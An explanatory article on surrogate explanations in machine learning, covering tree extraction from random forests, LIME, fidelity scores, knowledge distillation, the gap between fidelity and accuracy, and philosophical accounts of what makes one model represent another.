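# Surrogate explanations and functional similarity: when does a simpler model represent a black-box model?

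## What is a surrogate explanation, and how is one built?

A surrogate explanation explains a complicated model by using a simpler one that returns roughly the same outputs for the same inputs. People study the simpler model, perhaps a short list of rules or a handful of weights, and take what they find to be true of the complicated model too. Surrogate explanations are used mostly in machine learning, where programs learn their behaviour from data and the most accurate programs are often the hardest to understand.

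A trained model is a function: it assigns an output to every input. The input may be a patient's record and the output a probability of death, or the input a photograph and the output the label "wolf". People call such a function a black box when they can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow the steps between. Some models are too large to follow. A random forest takes a vote among hundreds of decision trees, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions. Anyone can read a single tree, but nobody can keep hundreds in mind. A neural network runs its input through layers of arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, the philosopher Páez borrows Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, which says that a process is opaque when one cannot break it down into modular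 steps, each acceptable alone and in combination with the others. A model can also be a black box because its owner keeps its workings secret. A hospital that buys risk predictions may receive only the predictions. The interfaces to most widely used language models reveal at best the log-probabilities of the words they might produce, according to *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026).

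A surrogate, written g, is a model that people study in place of a complicated target model, written f. The surrogate is usually simpler than the target, though sometimes it is only easier to access. People use g because it is functionally similar to f, meaning that g(x) is close to f(x) over some stated range of inputs. Functionally similar models can still have different mechanisms, which are the internal steps and intermediate quantities that lead from input to output. For example, a child who looks up seven times eight in a printed table and a child who adds up eight sevens both answer 56. Their answers match over the range of the table, but their mechanisms have almost nothing in common. The answers stop matching for products outside the table, such as 13 times 17, because only the second child can work them out.

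*Latent Debate* (2025), which proposes surrogates for language models, distinguishes conventional surrogates from structured ones. A conventional surrogate S of a model M has to satisfy only S(x) ≈ M(x). If M computes an intermediate quantity h(x) on the way to its output, a structured surrogate must also contain a counterpart ĥ with ĥ(x) ≈ h(x). The original surrogate methods produce conventional surrogates.

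Intervening on a model means setting a variable to a chosen value and observing what changes, to find out what the output depends on. Intervening on an input requires no access to the inside of the model. For example, a user can change "smoker" from yes to no in a patient's record, run the model again and compare the outputs. Intervening on an internal state, such as overwriting the value of one unit halfway through a neural network, requires access to the network itself, so an outsider who can only send queries cannot do it.

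### Emulators, and models of models

Engineers also use "surrogate" for a fast statistical model that stands in for a slow simulation. A simulation of the air flowing over a wing, for example, may be too slow to run for every design under consideration, so engineers run it on a limited number of designs and fit the model to the results. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, call such a model an emulator and distinguish it from the interpretable proxies of explainable machine learning. Emulators are built to save time, whereas an explanatory surrogate fails if people can't understand it, even if it runs fast. Emulators are often black boxes themselves, and according to Palar and colleagues they tend to obscure the link between design and physical response still further, because they add assumptions and uncertainty of their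 own.

Explanatory surrogates also differ from the simple models of the natural sciences. The Lotka–Volterra equations and a detailed ecological simulation both describe predators and prey, whereas a surrogate describes another model. Páez accordingly calls surrogates models of models. People therefore train and evaluate a surrogate against the original model's predictions. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) trained a random forest to predict students' grades and then fitted a decision tree to the forest's predictions. The forest's mean squared error was 4.47 against the real grades, while the tree's was only 0.40 against the forest's predictions. A tree that close to the forest will repeat most of its errors about students, which is desirable in an explanation of the forest.

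### A global surrogate: one tree for a whole forest

A global surrogate stands in for its target model over the whole range of inputs. In the classic case, Bastani and colleagues extracted a single decision tree from a random forest that sorts patients into high and low risk of type II diabetes. They had records of 578 patients from one healthcare provider, with about 380 features per patient, covering age, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory tests. Fitting a readable tree directly to so few patients is hard because each question divides the data. After four or five questions, only a handful of the 404 training patients remain on a branch, and the next question fits chance patterns among them. Access to the forest removes this shortage because it can label any number of invented patients.

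1. Fit a probability distribution P (a mixture of Gaussians) to the training patients' features, leaving aside only the outcome, whether each patient turned out to have diabetes. P is the source of invented patients.
2. Start with a tree that consists of one leaf, and give it the label that the forest assigns most often.
3. For each leaf, draw new patients from P who satisfy every condition on the path to that leaf (1,000 in the diabetes study), and run the forest on them to obtain their labels.
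4. For every feature i and threshold t, compute how well the question "is xᵢ ≤ t?" would separate the high-risk labels from the low-risk ones.
5. Split the leaf that offers the largest gain, label the two new leaves by majority, and return to step 3 until the tree reaches its maximum size.

The measure in step 4 is Gini impurity. For a group of patients who meet a condition C,

H(C) = (1 − Σ Pr[f(x) = y | C]²) · Pr[C],

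where the sum runs over the labels y. The gain of a split is the impurity of the parent group minus the impurities of its two children. If the forest labels half of all patients high-risk, the impurity at the root is 0.5. A question that divides them into two equal halves, one 90% high-risk and the other 90% low-risk, leaves a total of 0.18, a gain of 0.32.

Step 3 improves on earlier methods. An older algorithm for "born-again" trees draws samples from the whole distribution P and discards the samples that do not reach the leaf in question, so few remain deep in the tree. Bastani and colleagues draw directly from the part of P that leads to the leaf. When they extracted ten trees from the same forest with 20,000 samples per split, pairs of trees agreed on 67% of their questions on average, compared with 25% for the born-again method. They also prove that, as the number of samples grows,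 the extracted tree converges on the tree that the same procedure would produce with unlimited data. This theorem covers only sampling error, so a 31-node tree may still differ greatly from the forest even with unlimited data. With yes-or-no features, a big enough tree can match any function exactly, but it may need on the order of 2ᵈ leaves for d features, and users struggled with trees that had more than 32 leaves.

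Fidelity is how closely a surrogate agrees with its target on some reference distribution, meaning a set of inputs with their frequencies. In *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, a longer account of the study, Bastani, Bastani and Kim measure fidelity by the area under the ROC curve, one of several scores in use. This is the chance that the surrogate ranks a patient whom the forest labels high-risk above one whom the forest labels low-risk. On held-out patients, the extracted tree scored 0.94, while an ordinary decision tree and a list of rules both scored below 0.88. The forest itself scored 0.84 against the patients' actual diagnoses.

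Bastani and colleagues tested whether people could read an extracted tree with 31 nodes. They recruited 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning, who each answered five questions about the tree and five matching questions about the rule list, such as which patients a stop-smoking programme should target. The students did better with the tree (p = 0.02), although it was much larger than the rule list. In a rule list, the first line that applies determines the prediction, but many students kept reading past it. On a question that depended on this, 65% answered correctly, compared with 91% on the matching tree question.

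A correct answer in that study is correct about the surrogate. Bastani and colleagues therefore computed the forest's own answers to four of the five questions. For the smoking question they compared the forest's average output for smokers of a certain age with its output for the same people after an intervention on the input:

E[f(x) | C, do(C′)] − E[f(x) | C],

where C picks out the smokers and do(C′) sets "smoker" to false. A negative value means that quitting lowers the predicted risk. The tree's answers matched the forest's on all four questions and the rule list's on three. Four questions make a thin test, though the smoking question does probe how the forest responds to a change, which agreement on ordinary patients leaves unexamined.

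The team then showed the tree to three physicians, who singled out one branch. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, a diagnosis of nail fungus or abdominal pain changed the classification from high risk to low. Neither condition protects against diabetes. The physicians guessed that these patients had at least seen a doctor recently, and that the doctor had already taken steps to prevent the disease. Bastani and colleagues found support for this guess in records of 9,370 patients from other providers. In the same age and cholesterol group, people with no visit in the past year had diabetes more often than people with one. The branch described the forest accurately, since the forest shows the same pattern, but it was medically wrong. A clinic that acted on it might withdraw preventive care from patients whose risk was low because they had received that care.

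### A local surrogate: LIME

A doctor treating one patient may need an explanation of only that patient's prediction, not of the whole model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed explaining one prediction at a time with a surrogate that has to match the target only near that input. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), is "model-agnostic" because it treats the target as a black box and so works on any classifier.

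Suppose the input x is a newsgroup message and f(x) is the probability that it comes from a group on atheism. The classifier may convert words into vectors that people can't interpret, so LIME uses a simpler description x′, a string with a one for each word present. It then perturbs the message by switching a random selection of ones to zero, which deletes those words. LIME converts each shortened version z′ back into the form z that the classifier accepts, and the classifier returns f(z). Thousands of these queries produce a small data set that pairs each set of remaining words with the resulting probability. For photographs, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

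A version that has lost most of its words is poor evidence about the original message. LIME therefore weights each version by its proximity to x,

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where D is a distance and σ controls how fast the weight falls off. The surrogate is a weighted sum, g(z′) = w · z′, and its loss is the proximity-weighted squared disagreement with the target:

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

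A sum over hundreds of words could fit well but be too long for a person to understand. LIME therefore adds a penalty for complexity, Ω(g), and searches a family of simple models for the g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). For text, the penalty is a hard limit: zero for up to K words and infinite beyond that. Finding the best K words is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues first choose K words with the lasso, a form of regression that drives most weights to zero, and then fit the remaining weights by least squares. Each weight is an attribution, a number measuring how much one part of the input contributed to the output.

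Such weights cannot fully represent a target that depends on two words appearing together. Suppose a message consists of the words "free" and "prize", and f returns 1 when both appear and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, both words get the same weight w. If every version counts equally, the loss is (1 − 2w)² + 2w², which is smallest at w = 1/3, so g returns 2/3 for the full message instead of 1. If the one-word versions count a tenth as much, w rises to about 0.48 and g returns 0.95, a good fit at x. But g still returns 0.48 when either word is missing, where the target returns 0. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the target is highly non-linear even close to x, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The method can also fail because of the choice of parts. For example, a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to a tone that no single patch contains.

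Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers that they had trained to use at most ten words for any one review. They therefore knew which words mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. LIME also showed that a classifier that told atheist from Christian messages with 94% accuracy relied largely on header words such as "Posting" and "Host". Its accuracy fell to 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who looked at ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it. After they saw which patches LIME picked out, 3 trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

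### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

LIME can use a simple surrogate because the surrogate only has to match its target over a small region of inputs. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) call the size of this region coverage and treat it as a third quantity alongside complexity and fidelity. A straight line approximates a winding decision boundary well over a small enough region but badly over the whole input space. Near-perfect fidelity is therefore easy to get on a tiny region, but such a surrogate is of little use. A deeper tree can follow more of the boundary, but it takes longer to read.

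In their experiments, the size of the patch changed the explanation. They used a neural network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. They drew spheres of different radii around one input, sampled 2,000 points inside each, and fitted a logistic regression to the network's labels. One feature had a positive coefficient in the widest sphere but a negative one in smaller spheres, where fidelity was higher. Two properly fitted surrogates of the same network therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether that feature counts for or against the classification.

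Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) argue in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* that surrogate trees of complex models grow too large to read. Their system instead describes the target model with many separate rules, and the user decides how faithful, broad and long a rule should be. Data analysts at a bank tried the system on a financial data set.

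Building a local surrogate also requires choosing which neighbourhood of inputs to sample. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) compares six methods that sample a neighbourhood, query the target model there and fit a simple model to the results. The methods define the neighbourhood very differently. For tables of numbers, LIME samples around the input being explained. GSLS finds the nearest point at which the target's decision flips and samples around that point. KernelSHAP fixes some of the input's features at their actual values and averages over the rest.

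Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant a loan. A surrogate fitted to samples around the applicant shows what changes the model's output among similar people, while one fitted around the nearest point where the decision flips shows what separates this applicant from an acceptance. Each surrogate can be accurate in its own region, and the meaning of its weights depends on that region. Poyiadzi and colleagues ran LIME and KernelSHAP with their default settings on a single prediction of a random forest and got conflicting explanations, with no basis for a practitioner to choose between them. Part of the trouble is that both are presented as the explanation of the prediction, when they describe different aspects of the model. Páez notes that small changes in the input easily alter local explanations, and recommends at least combining them with global surrogates.

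### Surrogates in 2025 and 2026

LIME and tree extraction are about a decade old, but their method has stayed in use longer than the models of that time. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a review of statistical and foundation models, still lists local surrogates as a way to make a model's behaviour visible, provided that the analyst states the neighbourhood, reports how well the surrogate fits within it, and checks that the result holds when the random seed and baseline change.

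The models that surrogates are built to explain have changed more than the method of building them. In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) fitted regressions to the answers of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded. In one experiment, they invented 20,000 patients by drawing an age, a sex, a race and a blood creatinine level for each. They described each patient in a prompt and asked the language models to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. The regression had the same form as the standard clinical formula, so its coefficients were easy to compare with the formula's. With the other inputs equal, describing a patient as Black multiplied the estimate by 1.153 in the regression for GPT-4, 1.227 in the one for Claude and 1.008 in the one for Gemini. The 2009 clinical formula used a multiplier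 of 1.159, an adjustment medicine has since abandoned. The language models' own estimates clustered at particular values, a pattern the regressions smoothed out.

In a companion experiment on heart disease, Han and colleagues tested the surrogates on 357,113 people in the UK Biobank, a large health database. The surrogate of GPT-4 ranked people by risk slightly better than a standard risk equation, with a concordance of 0.736 against 0.726. This result measures how well the regression predicts patients' risk. Data from real patients can show how well the regression represents GPT-4 only if GPT-4 receives their records too.

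Sometimes the surrogate is no simpler than its target. For example, Chlenski and colleagues study open language models, whose internals researchers can inspect, as surrogates for closed ones.

Language models can now write surrogates too. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra query access to 32 models that predict death or dependency after a stroke from 25 clinical variables. For each model, it wrote a formula made of linear terms, bends and products. These formulas explained an average of 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs, compared with 95.9% for surrogates fitted by an analyst. But they were also three times as long, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42, and Liu and Yang acknowledge that no clinician could understand one at a glance. The trade-off between fidelity and complexity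 remains even when a more capable system writes the surrogate.

The queries also helped find flaws in the models. Liu and Yang had planted a flaw in 24 of them, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed, and GPT-6 Astra found it in 69 of 72 runs. A script written by people who knew what kinds of flaw to expect found all 24. The queries were much less useful for making medical discoveries. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 relationships outside the established risk factors from the eight models without planted flaws, and 11% of these held in patients who entered the trial later, compared with 6% of pairs picked at random. Much of what a flexible model contains beyond the known risk factors is noise, and a faithful surrogate reproduces it.

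## What does a fidelity score measure?

Fidelity scores from different studies often measure different things. The diabetes tree's 0.94 is the chance that it ranks two patients in the same order as the forest, while the 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra's formulas is the share of variation they explain. Converting one number into the other requires the underlying predictions. In *ExplainReduce* (2025), fidelity is an average loss, so lower is better. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the metrics from 362 publications on evaluating explanations into 41 groups. One group, with 34 publications, compares a surrogate's outputs with those of its target. Few metrics in any group come with a threshold for a good explanation.

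### The main scores

For a classifier, the simplest score is the agreement rate, the share of inputs to which the surrogate and the target give the same label. For N inputs x₁, …, x_N from the reference distribution, it is

A = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ)],

where 1[·] equals 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they differ.

When one label is very common, a useless surrogate can have a high agreement rate. Suppose a bank's fraud model answers "no" to 95% of transactions. A surrogate that always answers "no" agrees with it 95% of the time, though it contains no information about which transactions the model flags. Cohen's kappa, a score first proposed for comparing human raters, corrects for this:

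κ = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

Here A₀ is the agreement expected if the two models assigned labels independently, each at its usual rate. The target outputs "no" 95% of the time and the surrogate always outputs "no", so A₀ = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, and κ = 0. Separate agreement rates for each label show the same failure, since the surrogate matches all of the target's "no" outputs and none of its "yes" outputs.

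The two models' accuracy also limits how much they can disagree. If each is wrong on 10% of inputs, they disagree on at most 20%, even if nobody built one to imitate the other. They may also disagree on none, so equal accuracy does not show whether they make the same mistakes. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde et al., 2023), a survey of more than 50 similarity measures, therefore recommends measures that control for chance agreement and error rates. It also warns against a universal cut-off. A 5% disagreement may be low for a hard problem with many classes but high for an easy yes-or-no question.

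Agreement rates do not depend on how confident either model is. When the models output probabilities, researchers can compare the whole distribution over labels, often with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(f ‖ g) = Σ f(y | x) · log[f(y | x) / g(y | x)],

where the sum runs over the labels y. They then average the result over the inputs. Suppose the target gives "yes" a probability of 0.51. A surrogate that gives it 0.49 picks the opposite label, but the divergence is only 0.0008. A surrogate that gives it 0.99 picks the same label, with a divergence of 1.57. The divergence changes if f and g trade places, and it becomes infinite if the surrogate rules out a label that the target considers possible. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each model with the average of the two.

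The score also depends on the scale used to compare outputs. A neural network usually computes a raw number for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a surrogate whose logits are all 5 too high still matches the network's probabilities exactly. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) recommends comparing probabilities, because logits have no fixed range and averaging the error over all of them dilutes the error on the predicted class.

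For a target that outputs a number, the usual starting point is the mean squared error, the average of (f(x) − g(x))². This error is hard to interpret on its own. The grade tree's error of 0.40, for example, is small if the forest's predictions vary widely and large if they barely vary. The coefficient of determination, R², builds in that comparison:

R² = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)).

A perfect surrogate scores 1, and a surrogate that always returns the target's average output scores 0. Surrogates that do worse than this average score below zero. During work on *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a coding mistake inverted LIME's local models and made their fidelity negative.

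All these scores are averages, so a surrogate can score well and still be badly wrong about a small group of inputs. They also compare only outputs. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) cites experiments by Guidotti in which explainers missed relevant features or gave them the wrong weight. In those experiments, high fidelity did not reliably indicate whether an explainer had made such errors.

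### One surrogate, several scores

A simple case shows how much a score depends on the inputs. Let the target be f(x) = x², let the surrogate be a straight line, and spread the inputs evenly from a − h to a + h. If x = a + u, then u runs evenly from −h to h, and

f(x) = a² + 2au + u².

A line can reproduce the first two terms exactly, but the best it can do for u² is to replace it with its average, h²/3. The best line therefore has slope 2a, and its mean squared error is the variance of u², which is 4h⁴/45. The term 2au, which the line does capture, contributes 4a²h²/3 to the variance of the output. Dividing the captured variance by the total gives

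R² = 1 / (1 + h²/(15a²)),

or zero if a = 0. The last column of the table takes the line fitted on inputs from 0 to 2 and scores it, unchanged, on the other ranges.

| Inputs | Best line | Mean squared error | R² of the best line | R² of the line 2x − 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 (a = 1, h = 1) | 2x − 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| −2 to 4 (a = 1, h = 3) | 2x + 2 | 7.2 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| −1 to 1 (a = 0, h = 1) | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0 | −26 |
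| 9 to 11 (a = 10, h = 1) | 20x − 99.67 | 0.09 | 0.999 | −49 |

On three of the ranges, the best line has the same mean squared error because the curve bends equally over any interval of that width. But R² runs from 0 to 0.999 because the outputs vary far more between 9 and 11 than between −1 and 1. Between −1 and 1, the best line is flat because the curve's fall on one side of zero cancels its rise on the other. The line's zero weight on x suggests that x has no effect, although x completely determines the output.

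Fidelity is therefore a property of a surrogate together with a reference distribution. The line 2x − 0.67 approximates x² closely on inputs from 0 to 2 and poorly from 9 to 11, so it has no single fidelity to x². Likewise, the surrogate classifier that always outputs "no" drops from 95% agreement to 50% on a set of transactions of which the target flags half. Correcting for chance does not remove this dependence. A surrogate that matches 90% of the target's "yes" outputs and 90% of its "no" outputs has 90% agreement on any mix of cases, but its κ is 0.80 if half of the target's outputs are "yes" and 0.43 if 5% are.

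For local surrogates, the evaluator usually has to construct the reference distribution. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) computes R² on artificial neighbours generated around the input being explained. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) draws 50,000 artificial inputs within a chosen radius and reports the root mean squared error. A surrogate can easily match the black-box model in a small region, so a fidelity score is hard to interpret without the radius.

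### How closely do students match their teachers?

An explanatory surrogate is usually too simple to match its target exactly. Research on knowledge distillation shows how closely a trained surrogate matches its target even without this limitation. In distillation, engineers train one neural network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. They usually want a smaller, faster network that is nearly as accurate, and the student isn't meant to explain the teacher. But it is still a surrogate for the teacher, and its fidelity is easy to measure.

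In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) often gave the student the same design as the teacher. A perfect match was possible in those cases, since the student could in principle end up with the teacher's weights. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, student and teacher agreed on over 99% of test images. For a larger network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, they agreed on less than 80%, even after the team added artificial images to the training set. When the teacher combined five networks and the team tried various ways of altering the training images, the best agreement was 86%.

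Even these figures overstate how much the students learned from their teachers, because two networks that are both good at recognising photographs will agree on many of them anyway. Stanton and colleagues also compared a teacher with students trained to imitate a different teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

The low agreement came mainly from the training process. In one experiment, agreement on the training images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and only 83% after 5,000. It reached nearly 100% when the student's weights started three-eighths of the way from random values to the teacher's final weights. Training from a random start had led to a different solution. Agreement also depended on which images were used to measure it. Heavily distorting the training images lowered agreement on those images, to 60% in one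 case, but led to better agreement on ordinary test images than some milder distortions did.

Stanton and colleagues found that a student with the same design as its teacher can become less accurate as it matches the teacher more closely. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern when students received only a fraction of the teacher's training data. The students still never agreed with their teachers completely, but those that agreed more also gained more accuracy from distillation.

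Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained 4,189 networks to measure how much distillation increases a student's agreement with its teacher. As a control, they trained a network with the teacher's design and starting weights on the true labels, with the training examples in a different order. On one set of photographs, the distilled students disagreed with the teacher on 15.1% of test images and the control disagreed on 15.3%, so distillation accounted for almost none of the students' 85% agreement. Distillation had a much larger effect when the teachers had learned from randomly altered images, with students disagreeing on 13.6% of test images and the control on 19.6%.

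In that second experiment, agreement rose by about 12 percentage points on images that the teacher got wrong and by much less on images that it got right. Mason-Williams and colleagues consider this a safety risk because students inherit their teachers' mistakes. In an explanatory surrogate, however, shared mistakes are desirable. They are better evidence of imitation than shared correct answers, which two networks can reach by learning the task separately.

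With language models, the choice of what to compare matters even more. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested distilled models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 19 tasks. Distillation raised the average performance of the smaller models by up to 10%. On mathematical problems, however, students that performed better did not reliably agree more with their teachers, and good students did not always reproduce their teachers' reasoning steps. The study compared the reasoning with BLEU, which measures shared sequences of words, so a student that reasoned the same way in different words would also score low.

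A language model can also give different answers to the same question, but the standard distillation method trains the student on only one sampled answer per question. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, found that this makes a student's answers less varied than its teacher's, while students from separate training runs still differ considerably. A student can therefore give one of the teacher's typical answers every time and never give the others. Comparing single answers would miss this loss, but measuring the divergence between the two models' distributions of answers would detect it.

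### Fidelity to the model and truth about the world

None of the fidelity formulas include the correct answers, so a surrogate can match a model closely and still predict real outcomes badly. This can happen because the model is wrong or because the surrogate misses the small part of the model that made it accurate.

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) measured fidelity and accuracy separately. For each data set, Eshbaugh trained a neural network and fitted two linear models, a surrogate fitted to the network's outputs and a baseline fitted directly to the data. The linearity score λ(f) is the R² of the best linear surrogate against the network f, or how much of the variation in the network's outputs a weighted sum of the inputs can reproduce.

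The first test used artificial data from y = x · sin(x) plus noise, with x between −4 and 4. The network fit the data almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), but λ was −0.01. Like x² between −1 and 1, the curve is symmetric about zero, so the best-fitting straight line is flat.

The second test used medical insurance costs, and λ was 0.92. Against the actual costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, the baseline 0.78 and the surrogate 0.67. The surrogate was highly faithful to the network but predicted costs worse than an equally simple model fitted directly to the costs. Some shortfall is expected, because least squares gives the baseline the best weighted sum for the data it is fitted to, but the size of the gap is more surprising. If all the figures came from exact fits to the same people, the surrogate's R² could be below the baseline's by at most the network's own error, 1 − 0.87 = 0.13, and it is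 0.11 below. Nearly all of the network's error would then have to be linear, and training normally removes linear errors easily. Part of the gap may therefore come from differences between the data used for fitting and for testing.

For the third test, Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices using only data from the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 both in that range and in the highest-income tenth, but its accuracy relative to the network differed. In the middle range, the surrogate's error against real prices was 0.199 higher than the network's. In the highest-income tenth it was 0.086 lower, because the network's error had risen from 0.519 to 0.927. In the lowest-income tenth, fidelity fell to 0.289.

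Surrogates do not always lose much accuracy. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* turns explanations into predictors and tests how well they predict real outcomes. In its experiments, their accuracy came close to the black box's. Checking whether a surrogate keeps what made its target accurate requires comparing its predictions with real outcomes, whatever its fidelity.

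Accurate predictions do not show how the world produces the outcomes. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, examine a common practice in science. Researchers train a model on brain scans, for example, explain the model, and draw conclusions about the brain. They usually check whether the model is reliable, meaning that its predictions match what happens, and whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the model computes. A high fidelity score does not establish faithfulness in this sense, because a surrogate can match a model's outputs while relying on different features.

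Oh and Jin use three cases to argue that testing a model's reliability and faithfulness does not support a conclusion about the structure of the phenomenon, meaning its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation. Researchers test reliability by comparing predictions with outcomes, and they test faithfulness by examining the model. Neither test takes the structure of the phenomenon as an input, so better scores on both cannot establish it.

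In the first example, which is real, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images, but explanations correctly showed that they relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of the body. Swapping these markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, and the markers indicated which source an image came from. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The explanations had presented markers and lung tissue in the same way, so readers needed knowledge of X-rays to tell which was related to disease.

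In the second case, the misleading feature predicts disease at every hospital researchers can test. Suppose sick patients are always positioned differently from healthy ones. A model that detects disease and a model that detects positioning then make identical predictions on all available data, so further validation cannot distinguish them. One sick patient positioned like a healthy one would reveal the difference, but the data include no such patient, and researchers would have to suspect that positioning matters before they could design that test.

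The third case has no misleading features. Two models match the phenomenon on every possible input, but the first uses the same internal steps as the phenomenon and the second uses different ones. Both are perfectly reliable, and each can have a perfectly faithful explanation. A scientist who infers the phenomenon's structure from the first model is right, but a scientist with equally good evidence who infers it from the second is wrong. The first scientist was lucky in the choice of model, and Oh and Jin conclude that a belief true by such luck is not knowledge.

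One reply is that reliable tracking can be enough to justify a belief. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions but not for claims about mechanism. Another reply is to design the model so that it can represent only the causal structure of the phenomenon. A faithful explanation would then describe that structure, but only because the designers had built it in from earlier knowledge. The model could still work differently from the phenomenon below the level of detail they fixed.

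The third case is more convincing for hidden mechanisms than for counterfactual claims. A model that also correctly predicts what happens when experimenters set the inputs shows how the outcome depends on those inputs. Ordinary validation data rarely include such experiments. For example, a barometer predicts storms well, but moving its needle does not prevent them. Oh and Jin's conclusion still holds because they count experiments on the phenomenon as evidence from outside the two checks, but it leaves more room for learning from models than the third case alone suggests.

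They also accept that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest how a phenomenon might work, if theory or other evidence supports the suggestion. The philosopher Emily Sullivan has defended this role. The diabetes study took this approach because the tree alone could not explain its branch about nail fungus.

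## What makes one model a representation of another?

Two models can give the same outputs without either one representing the other. In one distillation experiment by Mason-Williams and colleagues, the control network agreed with the teacher almost as often as the students did, but nobody would call it a model of the teacher. Philosophers of science have long debated what else representation requires. Most were thinking of models of the world, such as a scale model of a ship, but their answers also apply to models of other models.

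In *Scientific Representation*, Nguyen and Frigg separate the question of what makes a model represent its target at all from the question of what makes the representation accurate. If a shipbuilder uses an empty barrel as a model of a ship they have never seen, the barrel is a bad model, but it is still a model of that ship. Likewise, a decision tree can misrepresent a neural network only if it is a model of that network.

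An answer to the first question must satisfy several conditions. Representation has a direction, since a scale model represents a ship but not the reverse. Misrepresentation must be possible. A model must also support what the philosopher Chris Swoyer calls surrogative reasoning, which means that people can draw conclusions about the target by studying the model. The word "atom" refers to atoms but doesn't support this kind of reasoning, because people can't learn about atoms by examining the word.

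### Similarity in chosen respects

Nelson Goodman objected to the proposal that a model represents whatever it is similar to, because anything resembles anything else in some respect. In Nguyen and Frigg's example, a mug and a dog are alike in both being in East London. Goodman also asked which two of a green square, a red square and a red circle are most alike. The answer depends on the choice between colour and shape. Surrogates raise the same difficulty. One decision tree may match more of a network's labels while another uses more of the inputs the network relies on. Which tree is closer to the network depends on which similarity someone decides is important.

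Ronald Giere replied that a claim of similarity needs "respects and degrees", meaning in what way the model is like its target and how closely. The builder of a surrogate can specify both with unusual precision. In the claim "This tree gives the same label as the network on 94% of last year's loan applications", the respect is the label, the degree is 94%, and the range of inputs is last year's applications. The claim doesn't cover any other respect, including the steps by which the two models reach their labels.

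Combining many respects into one judgement of similarity requires a further rule. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, treats objects as collections of features and measures their similarity by the features they share and those that only one of them has. Weisberg (2012), in *Getting Serious About Similarity*, adapts this to scientific models and divides the features into attributes (states and patterns) and mechanisms (the rules that produce them). In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for example, coins on a chessboard move to a new square if fewer than 30% of their neighbours are of their own kind. The clusters that form are attributes, and the rule for moving is a mechanism. Philadelphia also has clusters, but its residents almost certainly do not all follow one simple rule.

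Write Gₐ and Gₘ for the attributes and mechanisms of a surrogate g, Fₐ and Fₘ for those of its target f, and |·| for the number of features in a set. If features of the same kind count equally, the similarity of g to f is

S = θ|Gₐ ∩ Fₐ| + ρ|Gₘ ∩ Fₘ| − α|Gₐ − Fₐ| − β|Gₘ − Fₘ| − γ|Fₐ − Gₐ| − δ|Fₘ − Gₘ|.

The first two terms reward shared features. The terms with α and β penalise features that only the surrogate has, and those with γ and δ penalise features that only the target has. The Greek letters are weights that the modeller sets to suit the model's purpose.

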